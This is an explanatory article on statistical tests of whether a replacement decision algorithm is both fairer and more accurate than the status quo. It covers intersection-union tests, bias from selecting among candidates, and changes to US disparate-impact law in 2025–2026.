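# Testing whether an algorithm chosen from data is fairer and more accurate than the one in use

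## The question, the measures and the law

A test of fairness-accuracy improvability is a statistical procedure for deciding whether an organisation could replace an algorithm with one that treats two social groups more evenly and is also more accurate for both. These algorithms make or guide decisions about people. One American hospital, for example, used an algorithm to choose patients for automatic enrolment in a high-intensity care programme, and in 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues documented that its benefits fell unevenly across groups. The algorithms lenders use to decide who gets a loan can also benefit groups unevenly.

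An organisation in this position can often reply that the unevenness is necessary for accurate prediction, and that a fairer algorithm would enrol the wrong patients or lose money on bad loans. Sometimes that is true. A regulator, a plaintiff or the organisation's own staff may doubt it and use a dataset to search for a replacement. But a search over many possible algorithms favours those that happen to fit chance patterns in the data, so the one chosen tends to look better than it is. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a hypothesis test of whether the replacement would also be better for future patients or borrowers. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues applied the test to the hospital's algorithm and concluded that a large gain in fairness was possible without a loss of accuracy.

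### Testing one algorithm for disparity

A simpler question, usually asked first, is whether the algorithm in use treats the groups differently at all. It can be answered without searching for another algorithm or comparing against one, and it is a convenient way to introduce the vocabulary of testing.

Suppose a lender's algorithm refuses 30% of all applicants, and six of the ten applicants from a small group. The null hypothesis, which is the claim the data would have to overturn, is that the algorithm's long-run refusal rate for this group is no higher than 30%. If the rate were exactly 30%, chance alone would produce six or more refusals in ten about 4.7% of the time. This 4.7% is the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as unfavourable to the null hypothesis as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

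The example becomes a test if we reject the null hypothesis whenever the algorithm refuses six or more out of ten. The size of a test is its highest probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Here the size is 4.7%, reached when the true rate is 30%; at a true rate of 20%, the test would wrongly reject the null hypothesis less than 1% of the time. A test has level α if its size is at most α, so this one has level 5%. Lowering the cut-off to five refusals would raise the size to 15%.

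Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. If the algorithm refuses half of this group, the six-in-ten rule detects it only 38% of the time, so failing to reject with ten applicants is weak evidence that the lender treats the group equally. With a hundred applicants and a cut-off of 39 refusals, the size is about 3% and the power about 99%.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, built a full procedure for this single-algorithm question. Auditors commonly compare the gap between a group's rate of favourable decisions and everyone else's with a fixed threshold such as 0.2, which treats a group of ten like a group of ten thousand. Ferrara and colleagues instead test the null hypothesis that the gap is zero. In large samples they divide the observed gap $SP_n$ by its estimated standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and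 obtain the p-value from the normal distribution:

$$p = 2\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|SP_n|}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

They use this formula only when each of the four cells (favourable or unfavourable decision, inside or outside the group) contains at least 30 people. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation. They start from a flat prior over the four cell probabilities, draw many values from the posterior, and reject equality if the resulting 95% interval for the gap excludes zero.

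Their results show how hard it is to detect a disparity in a small group. If the algorithm refuses 30% of the population, a group of ten needs six refusals before the disparity is significant, as in the example above. At a population rate of 40% it needs eight, and at 50% it needs nine. If the algorithm refuses 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members for the disparity to be significant, even when all of them are refused.

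The lender cannot learn from any of this whether it could do better, because a large, highly significant disparity may be unavoidable with the information available, while a modest one may be easy to remove. Testing for improvability is also harder, because the test compares the algorithm in use with an alternative that somebody chose after looking at data, and the alternative must do better on three criteria at once.

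### Accuracy and unfairness

In the notation of Auerbach and colleagues, an algorithm $a$ takes a person's recorded characteristics $X$ and returns a decision $a(X)$. The decision ought to depend on an outcome $Y$ that is unknown when the decision is made, such as a patient's true need for care or whether a borrower will repay. Each person belongs to one of two groups, $r$ or $b$, and the algorithm may or may not use group membership as an input. The analyst has a sample of people whose $X$, $Y$ and group are all known.

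A measure of performance starts from a score $u$ for each decision and a normalising quantity $w$ that fixes whom the average covers. For group $g$ it is

$$U^g(a)=\frac{E[\,u(X,Y,a(X))\mid G=g\,]}{E[\,w(X,Y,a(X))\mid G=g\,]}$$

where $E$ denotes an average over the population. To obtain the share of correct decisions, the analyst lets $u$ equal 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and sets $w$ to 1 for everyone. To obtain the false positive rate, $u$ picks out the people selected without need and $w$ picks out everyone without need.

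The formula covers many common measures. An invented hospital has 100 patients in each group. In group $r$, 20 patients need the programme, and the algorithm selects 20 patients, 15 of whom need it. In group $b$, 40 patients need the programme, and the algorithm again selects 20, 18 of whom need it. With $Y=1$ for need and $a(X)=1$ for selection, three measures have the following values.

| Measure | Formula for group $g$ | Group $r$ | Group $b$ | Difference |
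|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classification rate | $P(a(X)=Y \mid G=g)$ | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
| False positive rate | $P(a(X)=1 \mid Y=0, G=g)$ | 6.3% | 3.3% | 2.9 points |
| Average need among those selected | $E[Y \mid a(X)=1, G=g]$ | 75% | 90% | 15 points |

The algorithm misses 22 needy patients in group $b$ and only 5 in group $r$. The classification rate clearly reflects this difference, but the false positive rate barely does because it covers only patients who did not need the programme, and group $b$ has the lower false positive rate. Selected patients in group $b$ have higher average need, which suggests that members of that group had to be sicker to be selected. Someone therefore has to choose the measure on substantive rather than statistical grounds before testing starts.

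Accuracy for a group is the value of the chosen measure in that group. Auerbach and colleagues use the word for any objective that does not directly concern inequality between groups, including a firm's average profit per customer. One algorithm is more accurate than another only if its accuracy is higher in both groups. Requiring only a higher average over the whole population would be weaker, since a gain for the larger group could outweigh a loss for the smaller. Higher values of an accuracy measure must also be better, so a false positive rate would need reversing before it could measure accuracy, though it can serve directly as a basis for unfairness.

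Unfairness is the absolute difference between the two groups, $|U_F^r(a)-U_F^b(a)|$. The subscript $F$ marks the fairness measure, which may differ from the accuracy measure, marked $A$. A hospital could, for instance, judge accuracy by the average need of those selected and unfairness by the difference in selection rates. Because the difference is absolute, a replacement that reverses the disparity without changing its size is just as unfair as the original. If a law protects only one of the groups, an analyst can count only the disparities that harm that group.

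### Improvement and its margins

The algorithm already in use, or put forward for use, is the status quo algorithm, $a_0$. Let $D(a)$ stand for the unfairness of an algorithm $a$, as just defined. A replacement $a_1$ improves on the status quo by margins $(\Delta_r,\Delta_b,\Delta_f)$ if all three of these inequalities hold:

$$U_A^r(a_1)>(1+\Delta_r)\,U_A^r(a_0),\qquad U_A^b(a_1)>(1+\Delta_b)\,U_A^b(a_0),\qquad D(a_1)<(1-\Delta_f)\,D(a_0)$$

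Suppose the status quo algorithm correctly classifies 80% of group $r$ and 70% of group $b$, and the replacement correctly classifies 82% and 77%. Accuracy rises by 2.5% in relative terms for $r$ and by 10% for $b$, while the difference between the groups halves, from ten percentage points to five. The replacement meets margins of (0.02, 0.05, 0.4) but not (0.05, 0.05, 0.4), because accuracy for group $r$ rose by less than 5%.

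With all three margins at zero, a replacement qualifies if it improves all three measures by any amount. If some algorithm in the permitted class does so, the status quo algorithm is FA-dominated (FA for fairness and accuracy) within that class. If none does, the status quo algorithm lies on the fairness-accuracy frontier. Positive margins require gains large enough to matter, while negative margins allow some loss. For example, $\Delta_r=\Delta_b=-0.01$ with $\Delta_f=0.2$ allows a replacement that loses less than 1% of accuracy in either group, provided it cuts unfairness by more than a fifth. Negative accuracy margins are useful in practice because the inequalities are strict, so a replacement that eliminated unfairness but left accuracy unchanged would fail at zero margins.

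The definition requires a replacement to do better on all three measures at once, so nobody has to decide how much accuracy a gain in fairness is worth. Auerbach and colleagues observe that people with quite different ideas of social welfare would agree on such a replacement. A utilitarian who cares about the population average would prefer it, and so would a follower of John Rawls who looks only at the worse-off group. However, the definition can't be used to judge replacements that improve fairness at the expense of accuracy, or the reverse, and many real proposals are of that kind.

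The class of permitted algorithms matters as much as the margins. A hospital has limited places in its programme, a lender may need a rule under which higher income never lowers an applicant's chances, and some uses of group membership may be unlawful. An analyst can build these restrictions into the class so that algorithms the organisation could never deploy do not count as alternatives.

The null hypothesis of an improvability test is that no algorithm in the class improves on the status quo by the chosen margins. In practice, the analyst applies a selection rule, which is any fixed procedure that takes a dataset and returns a candidate algorithm, and then tests whether that candidate improves on the status quo. The null hypothesis for a given candidate is a union of three conditions: accuracy does not rise enough for group $r$, accuracy does not rise enough for group $b$, or unfairness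 does not fall enough. A false rejection means concluding that there is an improvement when there is none. Power is the chance of finding an improvement that exists, and it depends on the quality of the search as well as the amount of data. A nonsignificant result may mean that no better algorithm exists, but it can also come from a poor search or a small sample.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

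American discrimination law separates disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a policy burdens one protected class (a group defined by race, sex or religion, for example) more than another, whatever its author intended. Auerbach and colleagues describe the typical disparate-impact case as a sequence of three steps:

1. The challenger shows that the policy has an unequal effect on a protected class. If this fails, the case ends.
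2. The organisation shows that the policy is a business necessity, meaning that it serves a legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If this fails, the policy is unlawful.
3. The question becomes whether a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists, a practice that would serve the same interest with less adverse effect. If one does, the policy is unlawful after all.

Courts have had statistical methods for the unequal-effect step since the 1970s, and tests for disparity in a single algorithm belong to that step. An improvability test addresses the search for an alternative. It assumes an unequal effect, because its definitions require the status quo algorithm's unfairness to be greater than zero. The accuracy measure represents the business interest, and the candidate algorithm represents the alternative. The null hypothesis is that no alternative exists, so the burden of proof falls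 on whoever claims that one does.

The translation is only as good as the accuracy measure. If a lender cares about profit but the analyst measures correct classification, a statistically sound improvement could still leave the lender worse off, and the lender would argue this in court. The margins also have a legal counterpart in the dispute over whether a disparity must be large as well as statistically detectable. Auerbach and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which six federal appeals courts endorsed asking about practical significance in employment cases, three opposed it, and three had no clear precedent.

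### The law in December 2026

When Auerbach and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, federal agencies enforced disparate-impact rules in health care, education, lending and housing. Most of that enforcement has since ended. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The law firm Thompson Coburn reports that the order directed agencies to give this enforcement low priority and re-evaluate ongoing cases. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and its effects have depended on whether the liability came from an agency's regulation or an act of Congress.

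The change has gone furthest under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Disparate-impact liability under Title VI rested on agency regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its regulations with effect from December 10, 2025, and the Departments of Education and Transportation made the same change to theirs. On July 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a final rule making the same change, effective immediately. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that HHS issued the rule without first inviting public comment.

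The HHS rule matters for the hospital algorithm because Auerbach and colleagues named HHS as the likely enforcer in such a case and suggested that it could use their test. Private plaintiffs cannot take the agency's place, because the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, as the National Law Review explains, bars them from bringing Title VI disparate-impact claims in court. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination.

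In lending, the main federal rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says the regulation had contained an "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability, since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule of April 22, 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The revised regulation took effect on July 21.

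Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three co-plaintiffs sued in Washington in May, arguing that the bureau had no authority to abolish disparate-impact claims because the statute permits them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations brought the second suit, which *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced on October 29. Unless a court sets the rule aside, lenders operate under a federal credit regulation with no effects test.

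The law on housing is less settled. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to rescind its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that courts should decide such questions, as Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) reports. The regulations date from 2013 and set out a burden-shifting framework for disparate-impact claims (HUD, 2026). The proposal was still pending in August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. Disparate-impact claims under the act would survive even if the proposal became final, because the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that they would become harder to enforce.

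The written law has changed least in employment, where Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, expressly provides for disparate-impact claims. But DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* records that the federal agency that enforces Title VII, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), announced that from September 30, 2025 it would stop investigating cases based solely on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that certain EEOC guidelines were unconstitutional, according to National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, as Workforce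 Bulletin points out, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

Much of the legal protection against disparate impact now comes from state law. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules on December 15, 2025, covering areas that include employment, housing and lending, according to Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. Illinois has also moved to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability in lending, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade association of lenders. A similar effort in Delaware stalled, while New York reminded lenders that its fair lending law still applies. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance on September 17, 2026, stating that federal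 and state civil rights protections remain enforceable. The guidance also covers health care, where Title VI no longer provides a federal way to challenge a hospital over disparate impact.

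## Theory of testing three requirements at once

The test checks whether a single candidate algorithm meets all three requirements for an improvement. The analyst must have chosen the candidate without using data on the people in the test sample. Choosing among many candidates on the same data creates a separate problem.

### The union null and the intersection-union test

Each requirement has its own component hypothesis, which is the claim that the candidate $a_1$ fails it:

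$$H_r:\ U_A^r(a_1)\le(1+\Delta_r)\,U_A^r(a_0)$$

$$H_b:\ U_A^b(a_1)\le(1+\Delta_b)\,U_A^b(a_0)$$

$$H_f:\ D(a_1)\ge(1-\Delta_f)\,D(a_0)$$

The union null is the hypothesis that at least one of these is true, and the alternative is that all three are false:

$$H_0 = H_r\cup H_b\cup H_f,\qquad H_1 = H_r^c\cap H_b^c\cap H_f^c$$

The superscript $c$ means "not", so $H_1$ is exactly the definition of an improvement.

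In an intersection-union test, the analyst tests each of the three component hypotheses at level α and rejects the union null only if all three tests reject. The largest of the three p-values therefore serves as the p-value of the whole test. Auerbach and colleagues preferred this to a single statistic combining the three conditions, because they would have had to choose its weights arbitrarily and it would be hard to see how the weights affected the test.

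The proof that the whole test has level α takes three lines:

1. If the union null is true, at least one component hypothesis is true. Call it $H_j$.
2. The whole test rejects only when the test of $H_j$ rejects, so $P(\text{all three reject})\le P(\text{the test of }H_j\text{ rejects})$.
3. The test of $H_j$ has level α, so this probability is at most α.

The argument doesn't require the three tests to be independent, and it works for any number of requirements. Berger (1980) illustrated this advantage in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* with an industry specification for upholstery fabric, which sets nine standards, including ones for strength, colourfastness and flammability. Some of the measurements are continuous, others are counts, and some are probably correlated. A realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to build, but testing each one separately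 is easy. The same is true of an algorithm's accuracy and unfairness, which an analyst estimates from the same people.

The three tests would need a correction for multiple testing if the organisation could claim success whenever the candidate met *any one* of the requirements. The null hypothesis would then be that all three component hypotheses are true, and each test would be another chance to reject it by mistake. With three independent tests at 5%, the probability of at least one false rejection is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, giving 1.67% for each test here.

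Statisticians call that second construction a union-intersection test, which is easy to confuse with an intersection-union test. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrected commenters who had attributed the wrong one to him. An intersection-union test needs no correction for multiple testing because, according to *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the union null wrongly.

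### Size and conservatism

The three-line proof shows only that the false-rejection rate cannot exceed α. Berger also proved that under mild conditions the test's size, meaning its highest false-rejection rate, is exactly α, so the bound cannot be tightened. The worst case is a candidate that meets two requirements by a wide margin and sits exactly on the boundary of the third. The tests of the first two requirements then reject almost every time, so the combined test rejects about as often as the third test does, with probability close to α.

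Let $\pi_r$ and $\pi_b$ be the probabilities that the two accuracy tests reject, and suppose that unfairness is exactly at its boundary. Berger's argument then gives

$$\alpha-(1-\pi_r)-(1-\pi_b)\ \le\ P(\text{reject }H_0)\ \le\ \alpha$$

As $\pi_r$ and $\pi_b$ approach 1, the lower limit approaches α. For example, suppose a candidate raises the share of correct decisions by exactly five percentage points in both groups. The gap between the groups stays the same, so at zero margins the union null is true. Suppose also that the test sample has 1,000 people per group, and that exactly one of the two algorithms, the candidate or the status quo, is correct for 10% of group $r$ and 14% of group $b$. The accuracy tests then reject about 99.97% of the time for group $r$ and 99.6% for group $b$, and the whole test wrongly rejects the union null between 4.5% and 5% of the time.

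*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* mentions a proposal to run the component tests at a level above α to make up for the low power of the whole test. In the case just described, component tests at 10% would produce a false-rejection rate close to 10%, so the extra power comes from accepting more false rejections.

Elsewhere in the null hypothesis, the test rejects much less often than α. If all three requirements are exactly at their boundaries and the tests are independent, the probability that all three reject is $0.05^3=0.000125$, or one in 8,000. The tests are rarely independent, and dependence can raise or lower this probability. When unfairness is the difference between the two groups' accuracies, as in the example, the probability is about four in a million. For the gap to narrow while the leading group also gains, the trailing group has to gain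 even more, which rarely happens by chance.

Requiring all three tests to reject also reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the chance that all three do is 51% when they are independent. Depending on how the tests are correlated, that chance can range from 40% to 80%.

### A worked example

Suppose the test sample contains 1,000 people from each group and all margins are zero. The analyst measures accuracy by the share of correct decisions in each group, and unfairness by the difference between the two shares. The status quo algorithm is right for 70% of group $r$ and 62% of group $b$. The candidate is right for 74% of group $r$ and 68% of group $b$.

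Both algorithms judge the same people, so only the people on whom they differ in correctness matter for the comparison. In group $r$ there are 100 of them: the candidate alone is right for 70 and the status quo algorithm alone for 30. In group $b$ there are 140, split 100 to 40. If $d$ is the gain in accuracy, $q$ is the share of people for whom correctness differs and $n$ is the number of people in the group, the standard error of the gain is

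$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

For group $r$ this is $\sqrt{(0.10-0.04^2)/1000}=0.0099$, and for group $b$ it is 0.0117. Group $r$ is clearly ahead under both algorithms, so the fall in unfairness is group $b$'s gain minus group $r$'s gain, or 0.02. The two groups contain different people, so the standard error of this fall is $\sqrt{0.0099^2+0.0117^2}=0.0153$. Dividing each gain by its standard error gives a z-value, which the normal distribution converts to a one-sided p-value.

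| Requirement | Status quo | Candidate | Gain | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group $r$ | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.0099 | 4.0 | 0.00003 |
| Accuracy, group $b$ | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.0117 | 5.1 | 0.0000001 |
| Unfairness | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0153 | 1.3 | 0.10 |

The largest p-value is 0.10, so the test does not reject at the 5% level, even though the evidence for both accuracy gains is very strong. The reduction in unfairness is the hardest of the three improvements to establish because subtracting one group's gain from the other's cancels most of both, while their sampling variances add. If the analyst ignored the pairing and treated the two algorithms' results as coming from separate samples, the z-values would fall to about 2.0, 2.8 and 0.7.

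With 1,000 people per group, unfairness has to fall by at least 2.5 percentage points in the sample to be significant. For a fall of two points to be significant, the test sample needs about 1,590 people per group:

$$n=\frac{1.645^2\times(0.0984+0.1364)}{0.02^2}\approx1{,}590$$

Here 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at 5%, and the two numbers in brackets are the values of $q-d^2$ for the two groups. A sample of 1,590 people per group is enough only if the new study observes the same proportions. If the true fall is two points, the observed fall will be smaller than that about half the time, so the new study has roughly a 50% chance of rejecting, compared with 37% for the original 1,000. An 80% chance requires about 3,630 people per group, or about 5,180 if the analyst mistakenly applies the Bonferroni correction.

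The margins also affect the result. Suppose the analyst had decided in advance to tolerate an increase in unfairness of up to a tenth, by setting $\Delta_f=-0.1$. The test would then compare the candidate's gap of 0.06 with 0.088 instead of 0.08. With the original 1,000 people per group, z rises to 1.7 and the p-value falls to 0.043, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. However, this supports only the weaker conclusion that accuracy rises in both groups and unfairness grows by no more than a tenth. Choosing this margin after seeing the p-value of 0.10 would invalidate the test.

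The calculation relies on the normal distribution and on formulas specific to this measure of accuracy. Auerbach and colleagues get their cut-offs from the bootstrap, which resamples the data and so also works for other measures. Their component tests have level α only approximately, in large samples, and they proved a version of the textbook theorem that covers this case.

### From fabric standards to drug trials

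The theory began with a related problem. In *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses*, Lehmann (1952) mainly studied the hypothesis that several parameters *all* lie at or below their limits. He showed that, under certain conditions, this hypothesis has no unbiased test. A test is unbiased if it is always at least as likely to reject the null hypothesis when it is false as when it is true.

Lehmann also proved a theorem about the reverse situation, where the null hypothesis is that at least one parameter falls short. Berger recognised that it applied to the intersection-union test. Under Lehmann's conditions, no monotone test of the same level has more power than the intersection-union test. A test is monotone if it never switches from rejection to non-rejection when every estimate stays the same or improves. One of Lehmann's conditions is that the parameters can vary freely. The worked example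 doesn't meet it, because the two accuracies determine unfairness. The proof that the intersection-union test has level α doesn't require this condition.

Berger was interested in industrial quality control. A buyer wants to accept a fabric only if it meets every standard, and the null hypothesis is that it misses at least one. The level of the test limits the consumer's risk of accepting bad fabric, and its power determines the producer's risk of having good fabric refused. Berger wrote that the test was so simple that someone must have thought of it before, but he had found no description of it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. He did find that Tsutakawa and Hewett had used the same idea in 1978 for the narrower problem of comparing two regression lines.

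Drug regulation is another application. To show that a generic drug is bioequivalent to the original, a manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs not much less and not much more of the generic than of the original. If $\mu$ is the average difference between the drugs, scaled so that the permitted range runs from −1 to 1, the null hypothesis is that $\mu\le-1$ or $\mu\ge1$. The standard procedure is to run a one-sided test against each limit and declare equivalence only if both tests reject.

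Berger's proof of exact size does not carry over to testing whether two drugs are equivalent, because a mean confined between two finite limits cannot be far from both. *The Emperor's New Tests* (Perlman and Wu, 1999) gives a different reason why the size is still α. If the true difference lies at one limit, the false-rejection rate approaches α as the measurements become more precise. With very noisy measurements the rate approaches zero, so the test almost never declares two drugs equivalent. Several statisticians considered this a defect.

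### Attempts at a less conservative test

A test looks wasteful if it wrongly rejects one time in 8,000 when the allowed rate is one in 20. Starting in the 1980s, statisticians tried to use up the difference by adding outcomes to those that lead to rejection, while keeping the size at α. Any such addition increases the power, since the new test rejects whenever the old one does and in some other cases too.

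Iwasa (1991), in *Admissibility of Unbiased Tests for a Composite Hypothesis with a Restricted Alternative*, describes a version for two requirements that Nomakuchi and Sakata developed in 1987, and traces its basic idea to Lehmann. At the 5% level, it amounts to dividing the range of p-values into 20 equal bands (0 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10 and so on) and rejecting whenever the two p-values fall in the same band. If a parameter is exactly at its boundary, its p-value is equally likely to fall in any band, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a band with the other, independent p-value, whichever band that is. The false-rejection rate is therefore 5% all along the boundary, whereas the standard test's rate drops to 0.25% when both parameters are at their boundaries.

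However, this test rejects when the p-values are 0.52 and 0.53 but not when they are 0.04 and 0.06. It is also valid only if the null hypothesis excludes cases where a parameter lies below its limit. If both parameters were far below their limits, both p-values would be close to 1, and the test would almost always reject. Iwasa conceded that the test was not practical.

Later versions control the false-rejection rate over the whole null hypothesis. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed one for normally distributed data with known variances and correlations. They calculated its power in an example with two requirements, a correlation of about 0.1 and an α of 10%. In the table, the true values exceed both limits by the same number of standard errors.

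| Standard errors above both limits | Standard test rejects | Enlarged test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 1.5 | 39.0% | 41.6% |
| 2.0 | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| 3.0 | 93.6% | 93.6% |

The advantage is never more than about five percentage points, and it is largest where both tests usually fail. Once a study is big enough to have a good chance of success, the two tests perform almost identically. An analyst would gain far more power in an improvability test by enlarging the test sample than by switching tests.

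Perlman and Wu objected to the enlarged tests on principle. They pointed out that one of two tests Berger published in 1989 can reject when both estimates are arbitrarily close to zero, the limit in that problem. Such data can't be strong evidence that both parameters are above zero. Berger's other test, which he called counterintuitive, can reject when both estimates are negative. When this test is extended to more requirements, some samples in which every sample mean is negative lead to the conclusion that every population mean is positive.

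The improved bioequivalence tests have a similar flaw, since some of them can declare two drugs equivalent no matter how large the estimated standard deviation is. Donald Schuirmann had already called this property unacceptable in a comment on a 1996 paper by Berger and Jason Hsu. Perlman and Wu argue that the standard test should not reject when the data are this noisy, and that the remedy for low power is to collect more observations.

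They also disputed that the standard test's low false-rejection rate was a defect. When every parameter is at its limit, the truth is further from the alternative than when only one is, so a sensible test should be less likely to reject wrongly. Nobody objects when the same thing happens in an ordinary one-sided test, where the false-rejection rate falls as the true value moves below the limit. The enlarged tests are more powerful but also reject true null hypotheses more often, so if both kinds of error count, neither test is better for all parameter values.

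Berger and Hsu defended their approach by arguing that size, power and unbiasedness are more fundamental than intuition. Perlman and Wu replied that telling scientists to disregard intuition would endanger the credibility of statistics. Lehmann, whose 1952 paper contained the initial idea for the enlarged tests, wrote to Perlman and Wu that he preferred the standard test.

Their case assumes, as they acknowledge, that the parameters could all be near their limits at once. If there were good reason to believe otherwise, some of the strange rejections might be defensible. That belief would be hard to justify for an improvability test at zero margins, because a search that finds nothing useful may well return a candidate that behaves almost exactly like the status quo algorithm, and such a candidate is close to all three boundaries. An enlarged test would also be hard to defend in a dispute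 over a real algorithm. Under the 20-band rule, p-values of 0.12 and 0.13 lead to rejection, but the test would no longer reject if the candidate had done better on the first requirement and the p-value for that requirement had fallen to 0.04.

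## Theory of how selection raises the false-rejection rate

The proof that an intersection-union test has level α applies to a single candidate that the analyst chooses before looking at the test data. If the analyst instead tries 20 candidates and tests the best one on the same data, that candidate usually performs better in that sample than it would on new data. Using the same p-value formula can then give a false-rejection rate far above α.

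If every candidate is exactly at the boundary of a requirement, the smallest of 20 independent p-values falls below 0.034 half the time, so an analyst who reports only that p-value will usually call it significant.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates the problem with programs that predict the flips of a fair coin. A given program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. Among 1,000 independent programs, there is an 18% chance that at least one does so, but that program will be right only about half the time on the next 20 flips.

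### Three cases with 20 candidates

Suppose the analyst runs three component tests on each of the 20 candidates at the 5% level, and all 60 tests are independent. The analyst reports the candidate with the smallest overall p-value, and so rejects the null hypothesis whenever at least one candidate passes.

If there were only one requirement, such as accuracy in one group, and every candidate were exactly at its boundary, each candidate would fail the test with probability 0.95. The chance that at least one passes is

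$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

With all three requirements at their boundaries, each candidate passes one time in 8,000, and the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is $1-(1-0.000125)^{20}$, or about 0.25%. This is a twentieth of the permitted rate, even though the analyst searched 20 candidates and reported the best.

This protection disappears if the candidates meet two of the requirements. Suppose all 20 clearly raise accuracy in both groups but leave unfairness unchanged. Each candidate then passes about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one passes is 64% again. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of candidates.

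| Candidates tried | One requirement at its boundary, two clearly met | Two at their boundaries, one clearly met | All three at their boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| 20 | 64% | 4.9% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 92% | 12% |

The union null therefore hides the effect of selection in some cases but does not remove it. Size is the worst-case false-rejection rate, so a search over 20 independent candidates has a size of at least 64%, however low the rate is in other cases. Even in the most favourable column, the rate rises above 5% at about 410 candidates, which is not many for an automated search.

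The worst case, shown in the left-hand column, is realistic. For example, a lender might replace an old scoring formula with a modern model that predicts repayment better in both groups by about the same amount. Its staff might train the model 20 times with different random settings and keep the version with the smallest measured disparity.

The false-rejection rate rises when the analyst selects on the result that decides the test, which is usually the disparity in a search for a less discriminatory algorithm. If the staff had instead kept the most accurate version, and its accuracy results were unrelated to its fairness results, the fairness test would still have a false-rejection rate of 5%.

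### The bias in the winner's estimate

Selection distorts the estimated size of an improvement as well as its p-value. Even when each candidate's estimate is correct on average, the winner's estimate is too high on average, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that this happens because an analyst is most likely to select a candidate when its estimate is unusually large. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so among 20 equally good candidates, the one with the highest estimate looks, on average, about 1.87 standard errors better than it is.

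To convert this to percentage points, suppose the group has 500 people and every candidate is exactly as accurate as the status quo algorithm. If a candidate or the status quo algorithm, but not both, is right for 10% of the group, the standard error of the candidate's measured gain is $\sqrt{0.10/500}$, or 1.41 percentage points. On average, the winner will appear $1.87\times1.41\approx2.6$ points more accurate than the status quo algorithm, which is 13 more correct decisions out of 500.

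The bias in unfairness is larger because unfairness is a gap between two groups. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the change in the gap is 2.0 points, and a search for the smallest gap will appear to reduce it by 3.7 points, nearly half of a true gap of eight points.

A larger sample shrinks this bias in percentage points but not in standard errors. With 50,000 people in the group, the winner looks only 0.26 points too accurate, but this is still 1.87 standard errors, and the false-rejection rate is 64%. The bias shrinks by both measures when one candidate is truly much better than the others, because luck then has little influence on which one wins.

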